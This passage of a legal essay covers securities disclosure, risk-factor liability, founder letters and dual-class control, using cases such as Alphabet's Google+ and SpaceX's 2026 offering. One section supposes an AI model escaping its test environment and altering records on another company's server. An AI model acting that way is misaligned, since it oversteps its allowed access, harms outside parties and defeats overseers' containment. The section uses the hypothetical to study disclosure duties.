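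The fifth sentence may be worth less than the fourth to a buyer with a securities claim, although it sounds like the strongest commitment. Larkfield's bad testing record does not contradict a promise to do better next year, and missing the deadline would not be enough either. The buyers would need evidence that Larkfield had no real plan when it wrote the sentence, such as having set aside no money or having already heard from the laboratory that the work would take three years. The sentence is mainly useful outside court, because anyone could check on January 1 whether Larkfield had published the results.

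### The incentive to stay vague

A lawyer reviewing this prospectus would probably recommend the second sentence, because it has no downside if Larkfield behaves well and creates almost no liability if it doesn't. The law firm Dorsey (2019) wrote that the Cigna decision had "effectively offered companies guidance" on describing their compliance policies, and pointed to the court's approval of language that suggested caution rather than confidence. Google's founders had similarly softened their claim about shareholders' returns in 2004.

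The advice to keep such statements vague applies whether or not the company means them. Even a careful company has accidents, and one careless manager could make a precise statement about its testing wrong. Careful and careless companies therefore use similar language, and investors learn to ignore it. Courts reject suits over vague statements because they assume nobody relies on them, and that rule helps make the assumption more accurate over time.

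A looser rule would also cause problems. If "we put safety first" could support a suit, every serious accident would produce one, and companies might stop saying anything about safety. The Second Circuit warned of "litigation-by-hindsight", in which investors find bad news and then search old filings for any statement on the same subject. That risk is a good reason to protect a company that meant its slogan and fell short, but a poor reason to protect one whose directors knew the slogan was false. However, if a court made an exception for knowing lies, plaintiffs would soon allege one in every complaint.

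A useful side effect of the rule is that investors have some reason to believe a specific statement, because making one exposes the company to liability. Larkfield's directors would be foolish to sign the fourth sentence without first checking the shipping records, and checking might well lead them to fix the problem.

Even if the puffery doctrine disappeared, stockholders would struggle to enforce a promise to forgo profit, because they can recover only if they lost money because the truth came out. Investors in UBS, Massey and Goldman lost money when misconduct came to light. But a company that quietly drops its mission to earn more may not harm its stockholders financially. If Google had announced in 2005 that it would never again give up profit to do good, its shares might have risen.

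## When a risk warning protects a company and when it misleads

Stockholders have more reason to sue over risk factors than over founder letters, because they usually lose money when a risk the company warned about comes true but may gain when it drops a promise to forgo profit. Courts also treat warnings differently from promises, since a company can't break a warning.

Companies often win when they cite a risk warning to answer a complaint that the forecast beside it was too optimistic. But Alphabet and Facebook both lost important rulings when investors claimed that the warnings themselves were misleading.

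### Forecasts and the warnings beside them

A risk warning can protect a company under the bespeaks caution doctrine. The best-known case involves Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In 1988 the partnership behind the casino sold $675 million of bonds to finish building it, and its prospectus said it believed the casino would earn enough to pay the debt. The casino didn't, and bondholders sued. In 1993 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of their suit because the partnership had also warned that the casino had no operating history and might not earn enough to cover the payments. A reasonable investor who read both passages would not have taken the partnership's stated belief as a guarantee.

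The court required warnings to be tailored to the forecast investors were complaining about. A general statement that all investments are risky would not have helped the casino.

Larkfield could use the same defense. If it forecast a profit of $300 million, warned that it might withdraw the solvent that brought in $90 million of that, and later did so, buyers could hardly complain when the profit came to $210 million. But the warning would offer little protection if the directors had decided before the IPO to withdraw the solvent. Milton Pollack, a federal judge in New York, illustrated this limit in 1996 with a hiker who knows that the Grand Canyon is a foot away and tells a companion to watch out for a ditch.

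In 1995 Congress wrote a similar defense into the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. Its safe harbor protects companies from private suits over forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. A company qualifies if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements", or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Several appeals courts treat these as alternatives, so a company with meaningful warnings may be protected even if its executives didn't believe the forecast.

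Judge Margaret McKeown, writing in the Ninth Circuit's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023), described how the safe harbor had protected Twitter. The company had told investors that it was gradually improving a product for promoting mobile apps and was "not there yet". It did not mention a software bug affecting the product, but it won because it had described future work and qualified the description.

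Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbor. The usual justification is that buyers have no earlier public reports to judge a new company's forecasts against, while the sellers have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Anthropic therefore can't rely on the safe harbor for anything in its first prospectus, although it could for forecasts in later reports.

A company going public still has the bespeaks caution doctrine. An older SEC rule, Rule 175, also protects forecasts in a registration statement if the company made them in good faith and on a reasonable basis. The Omnicare decision protects honest opinions, and courts will dismiss claims over puffery. But the company loses the chance to win simply because investors can't prove that it knew a forecast was false. Partly for this reason, companies put few numerical forecasts in a first prospectus. They do include many risk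 factors, and none of these defenses covers a risk factor that misdescribes what has already happened.

### The flaw in Google+

In March 2018, while Facebook was in trouble over Cambridge Analytica, Google discovered a flaw in its social network, Google+. Since 2015 the flaw had let outside developers collect details that users had marked as private, such as their email addresses and birth dates. Google kept only two weeks of access records, so it could not tell who had taken what, and could only estimate that it had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of people.

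Investors later alleged that Google's legal and policy staff warned in a memo that disclosing the flaw would probably draw "immediate regulatory interest" and would almost guarantee that Sundar Pichai, then Google's chief executive, had to testify before Congress. According to the investors, Pichai read the memo and approved a plan to keep the flaw secret.

In its annual report for 2017, filed before anyone found the flaw, Alphabet warned that concerns about its handling of personal information, "even if unfounded, could damage our reputation and adversely affect our operating results." In its quarterly report of April 23, 2018, Alphabet referred investors to the earlier warnings and added, "There have been no material changes to our risk factors". It repeated this in July.

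On October 8, the Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw and the decision to hide it, and Google announced that it would close Google+ to consumers. Alphabet's shares fell about $76 over three days, though most of the drop came on a day when the whole market fell sharply. Rhode Island, which managed public employees' retirement money, became the lead plaintiff in a suit under Rule 10b-5.

A trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Ninth Circuit revived the central claim in June 2021. Judge Sandra Ikuta held in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021) that a warning that something "could" or "may" happen can mislead a reasonable investor if the company knows it already has. Alphabet argued that it had fixed the software before it filed the April report. Ikuta replied that the fix did not remove the consequences of a three-year exposure for a company that depended on users' trust,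 and that the memo had described other weaknesses. She also rejected the argument that the flaw was immaterial because no financial or medical data had leaked and revenue was still growing.

Ikuta distinguished an earlier case that Tesla had won. Tesla had also warned investors that it might have difficulties, but it had acknowledged that it was already having some of them.

Rhode Island had challenged ten other statements, including Pichai's claim that Google had a "very robust and strong privacy program". The court dismissed the claims over all ten, mostly because the statements were puffery or aspirations. Alphabet's executives could praise its privacy practices without much legal risk, but the suit went ahead over a routine sentence that few investors are likely to have read closely.

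Alphabet asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that six federal appeals courts were split over whether risk factors must cover past events. The courts did disagree to some extent, since the Sixth Circuit had said in a 2015 case involving KFC's chicken suppliers in China that a warning about future harm generally implies nothing about the present. The Supreme Court declined the appeal in 2022, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to settle for $350 million without admitting wrongdoing.

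### Facebook's warning about misused data

Facebook's investors had a similar complaint about the annual report it filed in February 2017. In it, Facebook warned that "improper access to or disclosure of our data or user data" could harm its reputation and business. It added that someone might improperly obtain or use its users' data if outside developers had poor security.

By then, according to the investors, Facebook had known about Cambridge Analytica for more than a year. Facebook employees had called the firm "sketchy" in September 2015 and asked for an investigation. That November, Facebook paid Aleksandr Kogan, the researcher behind the personality quiz, to give staff a talk on what he had learned from the data. In December a Facebook executive told Cambridge Analytica that it had broken the rules. Facebook learned in June 2016 that the firm had received more data than it had admitted,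 and the firm's chief executive then refused to certify that it had deleted all the data. When the story broke in March 2018, Facebook lost more than $100 billion in market value within a week.

Facebook had a better defense than Alphabet. It had not claimed that its risks were unchanged, and it had disclosed that hacking had "occurred on our systems in the past". Newspapers had also reported much of the Cambridge Analytica story before the filing. Judge Edward Davila of the federal trial court in San Jose dismissed the suit three times.

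In October 2023, the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to revive the claim over the risk factors. Judge McKeown wrote that Facebook had presented improper access as "purely hypothetical when that exact risk had already transpired." Facebook's disclosure about hacking did not help its defense, because Kogan had collected the data through an app that Facebook allowed on its site. The newspaper stories did not help either, because Facebook had responded only that it was investigating. McKeown also denied Facebook the safe harbor, because it had warned broadly that it could not provide "absolute security" without meaningfully acknowledging the danger it knew about.

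Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented on this point. He read the passages as warnings that improper access could damage Facebook's business and reputation, and he said the investors had not shown that Facebook knew of any such damage in February 2017. McKeown answered that the breach itself made the warning misleading, even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow.

Bumatay's reading fits the grammar of the sentence better, but McKeown's is closer to how people understand warnings. If a landlord tells a tenant that a flood in the basement could ruin her furniture, she will assume that the basement is dry. If it was already flooded, the landlord would have a poor defense in saying that the furniture hadn't been ruined yet.

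The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal. Dorsey & Whitney's *Supreme Court Update* (2024) described the question as whether a company must disclose that a risk has materialized even if the past event poses no known threat to the business. Mann (2024), in *Justices dismiss Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data breach dispute*, wrote that even the more conservative justices seemed skeptical of Facebook's position at the argument on November 6. Sixteen days later, in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024), the Court dismissed the appeal in one sentence as "improvidently granted", meaning that the justices decided they should not have taken the case.

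The dismissal left the country without a national rule. The Ninth Circuit's decision still binds federal trial courts in nine western states, including California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group that had supported Facebook, objected in its *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) that companies would now overwhelm investors with disclosures of trivial past incidents. The worry is reasonable, but companies can leave out truly trivial incidents because investors can sue only over material omissions.

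The case then went back to Davila. Facebook argued that it would have made no sense to deceive the public through risk factors "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". Davila rejected this in the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), reasoning that companies file these reports to inform the market. On February 27, 2026, he let the claim over the risk factors go forward, but only for Cambridge Analytica's original acquisition of the data. The investors could no longer argue that the warnings were also false because Facebook gave favored companies access to users' data, since they had not made that argument on appeal. No jury had heard the case by then, almost eight years after the first complaint.

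The SEC acted much sooner. In July 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented the misuse of users' data as hypothetical. It neither admitted nor denied the charges. *Hypothetical Risk Factors* (2021), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, cited that case and Alphabet's as reasons to update old warnings.

### Silence and half-truths

Alphabet and Facebook got into trouble because they had said something about the risk. A company that is already public is sometimes safer saying nothing.

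Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule limiting the sulfur in ships' fuel to 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule with investors. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its shares fell 41%. Moab Partners, an investment firm, sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that an SEC rule, Item 303, had required Macquarie to disclose the threat as a known trend.

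The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the investors in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the Court that Rule 10b-5 covers lies and half-truths but not pure omissions. If a child eats a whole cake, she explained, telling his parents nothing is an omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth. Macquarie's investors could sue over the company's silence only if that silence made one of its statements misleading. The SEC can still punish a company that omits a required disclosure.

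Sotomayor contrasted Rule 10b-5 with Section 11, which makes a company liable if its registration statement omits a material fact "required to be stated therein". A company going public has to describe known trends and its main risks, so it can't avoid liability to buyers by leaving out a serious problem.

| | Registration statement for an IPO (Section 11) | Later reports (Rule 10b-5) |
|---|---|---|
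| Safe harbor for forecasts | No | Yes |
| Bespeaks caution doctrine | Yes | Yes |
| Warning that hides a past event | Company liable even if it made an honest mistake | Company liable if it acted intentionally or recklessly |
| Silence about a material fact that SEC rules require | Buyers can sue | Only the SEC can act, unless the silence makes another statement misleading |

The stricter treatment makes sense because a company in an IPO is selling its own shares, usually to people who have no other detailed account of its business. The rules for companies that are already public may loosen further. Corso (2026), in *SEC's Atkins Floats Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*, reported that the SEC's chairman had suggested protecting them from suits for not reporting the effects of highly publicized events. That was only an idea in February 2026, and it would not have helped Alphabet, because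 the public did not know about its problem.

### What a warning does not excuse

An investor who bought shares after an accurate and specific warning will struggle to claim surprise when the risk comes true. Critics of long risk sections sometimes suggest that a company can excuse almost anything by warning of it first, and they are right about this type of complaint.

A risk warning protects a company much less against people who aren't investors, because telling investors about a danger doesn't mean users have agreed to accept it. Facebook's 2012 prospectus warned about privacy, but the FTC still collected $5 billion and users still sued. Meta later warned about the youth trials and still had to pay the states.

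A detailed warning can even help people who sue the company. To prove negligence, they usually have to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and a signed document describing that harm helps them do so. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague warnings, although these are the least useful defense against investors' lawsuits.

A risk warning also doesn't release directors from their duties to stockholders or settle whether they met them. The stockholders' derivative suit over Cambridge Analytica reached trial despite everything Facebook had disclosed about privacy. If directors sign a filing that warns of a danger and then never ask what management is doing about it, their signatures may be used against them.

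The two Google+ settlements differed greatly in size. Google settled with users for $7.5 million, with payments of no more than $12 each, while Alphabet's stockholders received $350 million. The stockholders could point to a fall in the share price, but most users would have had trouble proving that the exposure cost them anything. Under securities law, hiding the flaw from investors cost Google far more than the exposure itself did.

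### A model that "could" act outside its limits

An AI developer going public would face the same problem if it warned that its models "could act outside the limits we set" when they had already done so. Anthropic has publicly disclosed incidents of this kind. In a hypothetical case, a developer's model escaped a test environment last summer and altered records on another company's server. The developer fixed the weakness and the other company recovered its records, but the developer told nobody else.

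The developer might argue that it had solved the problem, but Alphabet made that argument and lost. It might argue that its business had suffered no known harm, but Bumatay made that argument in dissent. In a California federal court, a better argument would be that the incident was immaterial. Investors presumably expect models to misbehave in tests designed to make them misbehave, and a minor failure inside a sealed environment probably wouldn't change their view of the stock. An incident that reached an outside company's server is harder to call immaterial, particularly if customers or regulators would have reacted to it.

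Lawyers have suggested a disclaimer as a simple fix. Mondaq's *Derisking Your Risk Disclosures* advised companies to state that describing a risk does not imply that it hasn't already occurred. That might help with incidents the company doesn't know about or considers minor. It seems unlikely to protect a developer that knew of a serious one, since readers still wouldn't learn about it. Disclosing a different problem wouldn't be enough either. A developer that disclosed only that its models sometimes give wrong answers would be in much the same position as Facebook, which had disclosed hacking but not the misuse of data by an app developer.

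The developer would be safest stating that a model had already left its test environment, describing what it did outside, and warning that this may happen again. If such incidents were frequent, the developer would have to say so, because "on one occasion" would be another half-truth. The drawback is that regulators and the owner of the server would read the same passage.

The developer's safety researchers would also need a reliable way to tell the people drafting the prospectus what had happened. In the Alphabet case, Ikuta had to find a strong inference that Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, knew about the flaw. Buyers suing under Section 11 would not need to show that anyone senior knew, so the developer could be liable because an engineer's incident report never reached its lawyers.

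If an incident happened after the first public filing but before the effective date, the developer would need to amend the filing. After the IPO, it would have to recheck the passage before each quarterly report, because a warning that is accurate when first published, as Alphabet's was, can later become misleading.

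## Directors' duties and votes: who can enforce a founder letter or override it

Investors who win a securities suit get money, but the court doesn't order the company to keep or drop its mission. A stockholder who wants either outcome has to use corporate law, by persuading a court that the directors breached their duties or by gathering enough votes to replace them. Courts seldom rule for the stockholder, so whether a company follows its founder letter usually depends on who has the votes.

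### What a letter leaves unchanged

A founder letter can't amend a charter, because an amendment requires votes by the board and the stockholders. After Google's IPO, its directors therefore owed the same duties as if Page and Brin had written nothing.

A stockholder has very few legal ways to make the company keep a founder letter's promises. Courts are unlikely to treat such general language as a contract, and directors who drop a costly promise can say they are trying to make the stockholders richer, which is ordinarily their legal duty.

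A stockholder who wants the company to drop the promise has a better argument in principle, but must overcome the business judgment rule. A court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company, and it will leave their decision alone if it had any rational business purpose. The stockholder can defeat the presumption by showing, for instance, that most of the directors had a personal interest in the outcome.

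Henry Ford lost part of a court case because he would not give a business purpose for his decisions. In 1916 he stopped paying special dividends at Ford Motor, where he owned 58% of the stock, and said he wanted to employ more people and spread the benefits of industry. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10%, sued. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay about $19 million in dividends, reasoning that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. But the judges let Ford build his new plant, saying they were not business experts. He could easily have argued that cheaper cars would increase sales, and he would probably have done better in court.

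### eBay against craigslist

A Delaware court had its clearest chance to rule on a founder's mission in a case about craigslist, the classified-advertising site. Craig Newmark, the founder, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, ran the site largely as a community service, with about 34 employees in a Victorian house in San Francisco. They charged only for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York.

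In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist from a stockholder who had been pressing Newmark and Buckmaster to charge for more of its services. eBay paid $32 million, of which Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each. Their agreement allowed eBay to compete with craigslist, but eBay would lose some of its rights as an investor if it did. In June 2007 eBay launched a rival site in the United States and then refused to sell its stake.

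Newmark and Buckmaster controlled the board, and on January 1, 2008 they had it adopt three measures. Under a rights plan, or "poison pill", craigslist would issue a large number of almost free shares if eBay bought more stock or sold a large block to anyone else. A staggered board, whose members come up for election in different years, meant that eBay could no longer elect a director by itself. The third measure offered stockholders one new share for every five on which they gave craigslist a right of first refusal. The two men accepted the offer and eBay declined, so eBay's stake shrank to 24.9%.

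Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster defended the rights plan as protection for craigslist's public-service culture. They argued that eBay might buy shares from their heirs after their deaths and turn the site toward profit. Chancellor William Chandler of Delaware's Court of Chancery rejected this defense in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010). He wrote that he admired their wish to serve communities, but that a for-profit corporation with other stockholders was the wrong vehicle for "purely philanthropic ends". He reasoned that because they had accepted millions of dollars from eBay, they had to promote the company's value for all its stockholders.

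Chandler used a stricter test than the business judgment rule, because directors can misuse a rights plan to protect themselves. The two directors had to show that the plan was a reasonable response to a real threat. Chandler found that they had made no serious attempt to prove that the culture increased profits, and that they had actually adopted the plan to punish eBay for competing. The plan was also poorly suited to its stated purpose, since the two men could preserve the culture as long as they held a majority, whatever eBay did with its shares. Chandler canceled the plan and the share offer.

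However, he let the staggered board stand and did not order craigslist to charge for anything. Newmark and Buckmaster kept running the site much as before, and in 2015 craigslist bought back eBay's stake. The case is therefore a narrower defeat for mission-driven founders than its best-known sentence suggests. Founders with a majority can accept modest profits for years, but they run into legal trouble when they take away a minority stockholder's rights to protect a policy that they admit isn't meant to benefit stockholders.

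### Giving the right reason

Chandler also described the discretion directors normally have. Under the business judgment rule, he wrote, a court will not question their rational judgment that charity, higher pay or a particular culture ultimately helps stockholders. A Delaware court had upheld a charitable gift on similar reasoning in 1969. Such a judgment can stand even if the benefit is distant or the directors turn out to be wrong about it.

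Suppose Larkfield's directors withdraw the solvent that earns $90 million a year. If they record in their minutes that they expected injury suits and a loss of customers' trust, a stockholder's challenge will almost certainly fail, even if no one sues over injuries. If they instead record that the withdrawal would leave stockholders permanently poorer and that they chose it anyway for the public's sake, the stockholder has a serious argument that they acted in bad faith.

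Page and Brin had already given the safer reason in 2004, when they wrote that doing good would serve shareholders better in the long term. Outsiders can't learn much from that explanation, because directors who would sacrifice profit for a principle have good reason not to say so and can use the same words as directors who never would.

### A duty to the whole economy

In 2022 James McRitchie, an investor and shareholder advocate, sued Zuckerberg, Sandberg and Meta's other directors in Delaware, trying to use directors' duties to make the company less harmful. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that wants investors to look after the whole market, supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024).

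McRitchie started from the fact that institutions with diversified portfolios own most of Meta's public shares. If a change to Instagram earned Meta an extra $100 million but cost other companies $300 million, perhaps because their employees were less healthy, a fund that owned 1% of every company would gain $1 million and lose $3 million. Zuckerberg, with 13.6% of Meta's stock and most of his wealth in it, would gain $13.6 million. McRitchie argued that directors who owe a duty to "stockholders" should act for investors like this fund, and that Zuckerberg's large holding gave him a conflict of interest.

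Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). He wrote that a company's directors owe their duties to people as holders of that company's stock, a point so basic that no Delaware judge had felt the need to state it. He agreed that harm to outsiders was a serious problem but thought corporate law was the wrong way to address it, partly because companies that disliked a strict Delaware rule could incorporate in another state.

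Laster also described a danger that the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock had pointed out in McRitchie's proposal. A fund that owns every company in an industry does not benefit when its companies compete hard. Directors who served such a fund might have their companies produce less and charge more, which would help the portfolio at customers' expense.

Laster wrote in the decision that directors should consider the harm their company does when it bears on the company's long-term value, and that they may not break the law for profit even if the fine would be smaller than the gain. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) raised the concern that his broad wording might still cast doubt on boards' freedom to take wider harms into account. The ruling is discouraging for someone hoping to enforce a founder's promise to do good,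 because even a stockholder who would be richer if the company behaved better cannot use the directors' duties to make it do so.

### Twitter's letter had no votes behind it

When Twitter went public in 2013, its prospectus included a letter, signed with the company's account name, promising that the business would always follow the mission of letting everyone share ideas without barriers. But each Twitter share carried one vote, and by 2022 co-founder Jack Dorsey, who had recently stepped down as chief executive, owned only about 2% of the shares.

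In April 2022 Elon Musk offered to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, 38% more than the stock price before he disclosed his stake. The board adopted a rights plan, then agreed to the sale ten days later. When Musk tried to back out in July, the directors sued to make him complete the purchase. They could lawfully have refused to sell, but once they decided to sell for cash, Delaware law required them to seek the best price, and they could not accept a lower one to protect the mission. After the sale, Musk owned the company and could interpret the mission however he liked.

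Twitter supports the claim that a letter is easy to override if its authors lack control, but Amazon is an exception. Bezos's letter outlasted his voting power because he had asked shareholders only for patience. A founder needs votes mainly to protect a promise that will cost other stockholders money, or one that a buyer can pay them to abandon.

### Google's shares without votes

Dual-class shares protect a founder only while the founder keeps enough of them. Google's ten-vote shares turned into one-vote shares when Page and Brin sold them, and every new share Google issued to pay employees or buy companies diluted the founders' votes further. Without a change to this structure, public stockholders would eventually have gained control.

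In April 2012 Google proposed a new Class C stock with no votes, which it would give to all stockholders as a dividend. The founders could sell their Class C shares, and Google could pay people with more of them, without reducing the founders' control. Page and Brin then held 56.1% of the votes and about 15% of the economic interest. Lee (2015), in *Protecting Public Shareholders*, reported that 85.3% of Class A holders voted against the plan. It passed anyway on the founders' votes.

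A Massachusetts town's pension fund and another stockholder brought a class action, which Google settled in June 2013, just before the trial. The founders had already agreed with Google to sell one ten-vote share for each Class C share they sold. The settlement made that rule harder for the directors to waive. Google also promised to compensate Class C holders if their shares traded below Class A shares over the first year. If the gap on a $500 share was 2.5%, or $12.50, Google would pay 40% of the gap, or $5. The percentage rose with the gap, and the payment stopped growing once the gap reached 5%.

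The Christian Science Monitor's *CEO's fight for control could cost Google half a billion dollars* estimated the payment at about $1.74 a share, compared with a possible maximum of about $22. Google paid it in May 2015 in additional nonvoting stock. Depository Trust Company's *Important Notice* (2015) gave the rate as 0.0027455 of a share for each share held.

The payment covered only the price gap that the new shares had created, and the founders received it too. Lee argued that it should instead have compensated stockholders for losing the prospect of one day controlling Google, which he thought could easily be worth billions. The rule on selling shares in pairs ends permanently if the founders' votes fall below 34%, even if they later buy more shares.

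Google defended the plan in court by arguing that the founders' control protected its long-term approach from short-term pressure. The founders had given the same reason in their 2004 letter, but investors who bought shares then had accepted a structure that would probably have expired. The founders used their votes to extend it, over the objections of most of the shareholders it was supposed to benefit.

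### Facebook's plan and its withdrawal

Zuckerberg tried something similar for a more generous purpose. In December 2015 he pledged to give away 99% of his Facebook shares during his lifetime, which would eventually have ended his voting majority. The following April, Facebook proposed issuing two nonvoting shares for every existing share, so that he could give away the new shares and keep his votes. Stockholders approved the plan in June, with the help of his own votes.

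Investors sued, arguing that Zuckerberg was getting decades of control for nothing. They alleged that Marc Andreessen, one of the directors negotiating for the other stockholders, had coached Zuckerberg by text message during the talks. In September 2017, a few days before a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify, Facebook dropped the plan. Zuckerberg wrote that the share price had risen enough for him to fund his philanthropy and still keep control for 20 years or more.

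Facebook's retreat shows that fiduciary duty can restrain even a founder who wins every vote, at least when he takes something for himself at other stockholders' expense. Suits to enforce that duty became harder to win in 2025, when Delaware gave controlling stockholders more protection in most deals if either an independent committee or a majority of the other stockholders approves. Google had used an independent committee in 2012, so under the new law a court might well have dismissed a suit like the Class C one.

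### What investors pay for founder control

Votes have some value even to investors who own too few shares to decide the outcome. Lee cites a study of American companies from 1940 to 1978, which found that shares with superior voting rights sold for about 5% more than otherwise similar shares.

In a 2010 study of American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002, Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found that a company's value tended to rise with insiders' share of its profits and fall with their share of its votes. The result was statistically weaker when they tried to separate cause from correlation.

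Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies that went public from 1980 onward with similar single-class companies. The dual-class companies had higher valuations at first, but on average this advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. In 2018, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, looked at 157 dual-class IPOs. He found that seven or more years after going public, companies that gave their founders extra votes with no end date traded at a significant discount to those whose charters set one. Companies that accept an end date may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the end date caused the difference.

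These studies measure what companies are worth to stockholders, which is a poor test of whether founders keep promises to do good, because a company that gave up profit for the public would also trade at a discount. The studies do suggest that investors are most willing to trust a founder in the early years, but a long-term promise has to last beyond them. Google, for example, dropped its weapons pledge more than 20 years after its IPO.

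### SpaceX's limits on votes and suits

SpaceX, Musk's rocket, satellite and AI company, went much further than Google or Facebook when it sold shares to the public at $135 each in June 2026. After the offering, Musk held about 82.3% of the votes and, according to Fortune (2026), 42% of the equity. SpaceX also owned X, formerly Twitter, through its merger with his AI company xAI that February.

According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect 51% of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. Only those holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. The charter also lets him run businesses that compete with SpaceX.

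SpaceX, a Texas corporation, used a 2025 Texas law to require anyone bringing a derivative suit to hold at least 3% of its shares, alone or with others. At the offering price, that stake was worth about $53 billion. Stockholders need the same 3% to put most proposals to a vote, and must have held it for six months. The company's bylaws send nearly all disputes to a Texas business court or, failing that, to arbitration, without juries or class actions. Someone suing a director must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

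| | Controlling holders' share of the stock | Their share of the votes | Limits on stockholder suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| craigslist, 2007 | 71.6% | 71.6% | No minimum stake |
| Google, 2013 | About 15% | 56.1% | No minimum stake |
| Meta, 2022 | 13.6% | More than half | No minimum stake |
| SpaceX, 2026 | About 42% | 82.3% | 3% for derivative suits; no class actions |

The suit over Google's Class C shares was a class action, which SpaceX's bylaws would have barred. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) described the arbitration scheme as a copy of federal securities litigation without class actions. Fortune reported that the California pension fund CalPERS and two New York officials objected to the company's governance rules before it published them. SpaceX acknowledged that courts might refuse to enforce some of its rules, though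 a federal court had already upheld a similar ownership minimum at another Texas company.

SpaceX also warned that if Musk sold enough of his Class B shares, another holder could take control and change the company's strategy. Even an investor who trusted Musk would have to worry about who might control the company after him. Newmark and Buckmaster had the same worry about their heirs.

### Why stronger duties would not save the letter

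Fiduciary duty protects stockholders from a founder who takes money or votes from them, but does very little about a founder who gives up a principle that costs the company money. Page and Brin were still directors of a Delaware corporation, with ordinary fiduciary duties, when Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. Those duties gave stockholders no useful claim, because the change opened up new business. SpaceX's rules make it easier for a founder to ignore other stockholders, but a founder can abandon a letter even where ordinary duties apply.

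A founder who wanted to be legally bound to a mission could write the commitment into the company's charter. In the Meta case, Laster said a charter could limit the company's purpose, limit the directors' powers, or redirect their duties. A stockholder could then ask a court to block or undo a decision that violated those terms. Delaware law already requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit against other interests.

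Even a charter clause banning weapons work would not have bound Google's founders if an ordinary majority could repeal it. Page and Brin still had most of the votes in 2025, so they and the board could have deleted the clause as easily as the company deleted the pledge. To bind them, the clause would have had to require a larger majority to repeal it, or the consent of someone they did not control.

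## What public benefit corporations told investors, and what they did

Every public benefit corporation (PBC) must name its mission in its charter. Delaware created the form in 2013, and six companies that went public as Delaware PBCs between 2017 and 2021 give some idea of how much a written mission affects what a company does: Laureate Education (universities), Lemonade (insurance), Vital Farms (eggs), Coursera (online courses), Warby Parker (glasses) and Allbirds (shoes). All six told investors that the public benefit might cost them money, but it is hard to find a case in which it clearly did.

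### What the statute requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the charter to name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. The requirement to be specific is easy to meet. Laureate named a positive effect on society from offering diverse education programs, which was already its business.

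Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance its public benefit against the interests of stockholders and of people the company materially affects. The statute gives no weights or order of priority. Pamela Marcogliese, a corporate lawyer quoted by Mintz (2021), saw this as flexibility, since directors have to consider all three but can decide how to balance them.

A director meets the duty to balance if the decision is informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Owning company stock isn't by itself a conflict of interest. Most charters spare directors from paying damages for honest mistakes, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. The statute treats a failure to balance as an honest mistake unless the director had a conflict or the charter provides otherwise. A stockholder who won a balancing suit would therefore probably get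 a court order changing the decision but no money from the directors.

This protection matters most when directors admit that they put the public ahead of stockholders. If Larkfield were a PBC, its directors could record that they had withdrawn the solvent for the public's sake, at a permanent cost to stockholders, and still expect to win in court. Newmark and Buckmaster would also have had a stronger defense in eBay v. Newmark, although directors who adopt a measure to punish a competitor are hardly disinterested.

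At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must give its stockholders a statement of the objectives and standards its board has set for the public benefit, facts about how well the company has met them, and the board's own assessment of the company's success. A company can commit in its charter or bylaws to publishing the statement or using an outside standard, but the law doesn't require either.

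### Who can sue

Customers, workers and neighbors cannot enforce the balance, because under the statute directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. When Coursera became a PBC in 2021, its chief executive, Maggioncalda (2021), wrote in *Coursera Receives B Corp™ Certification* that the company now had a legal duty to make a positive impact on society as well as a duty to its shareholders, but the public cannot sue to enforce the duty to society.

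In Delaware, only stockholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of its shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Delaware sets no minimum holding for an ordinary derivative suit, according to Open Casebook.

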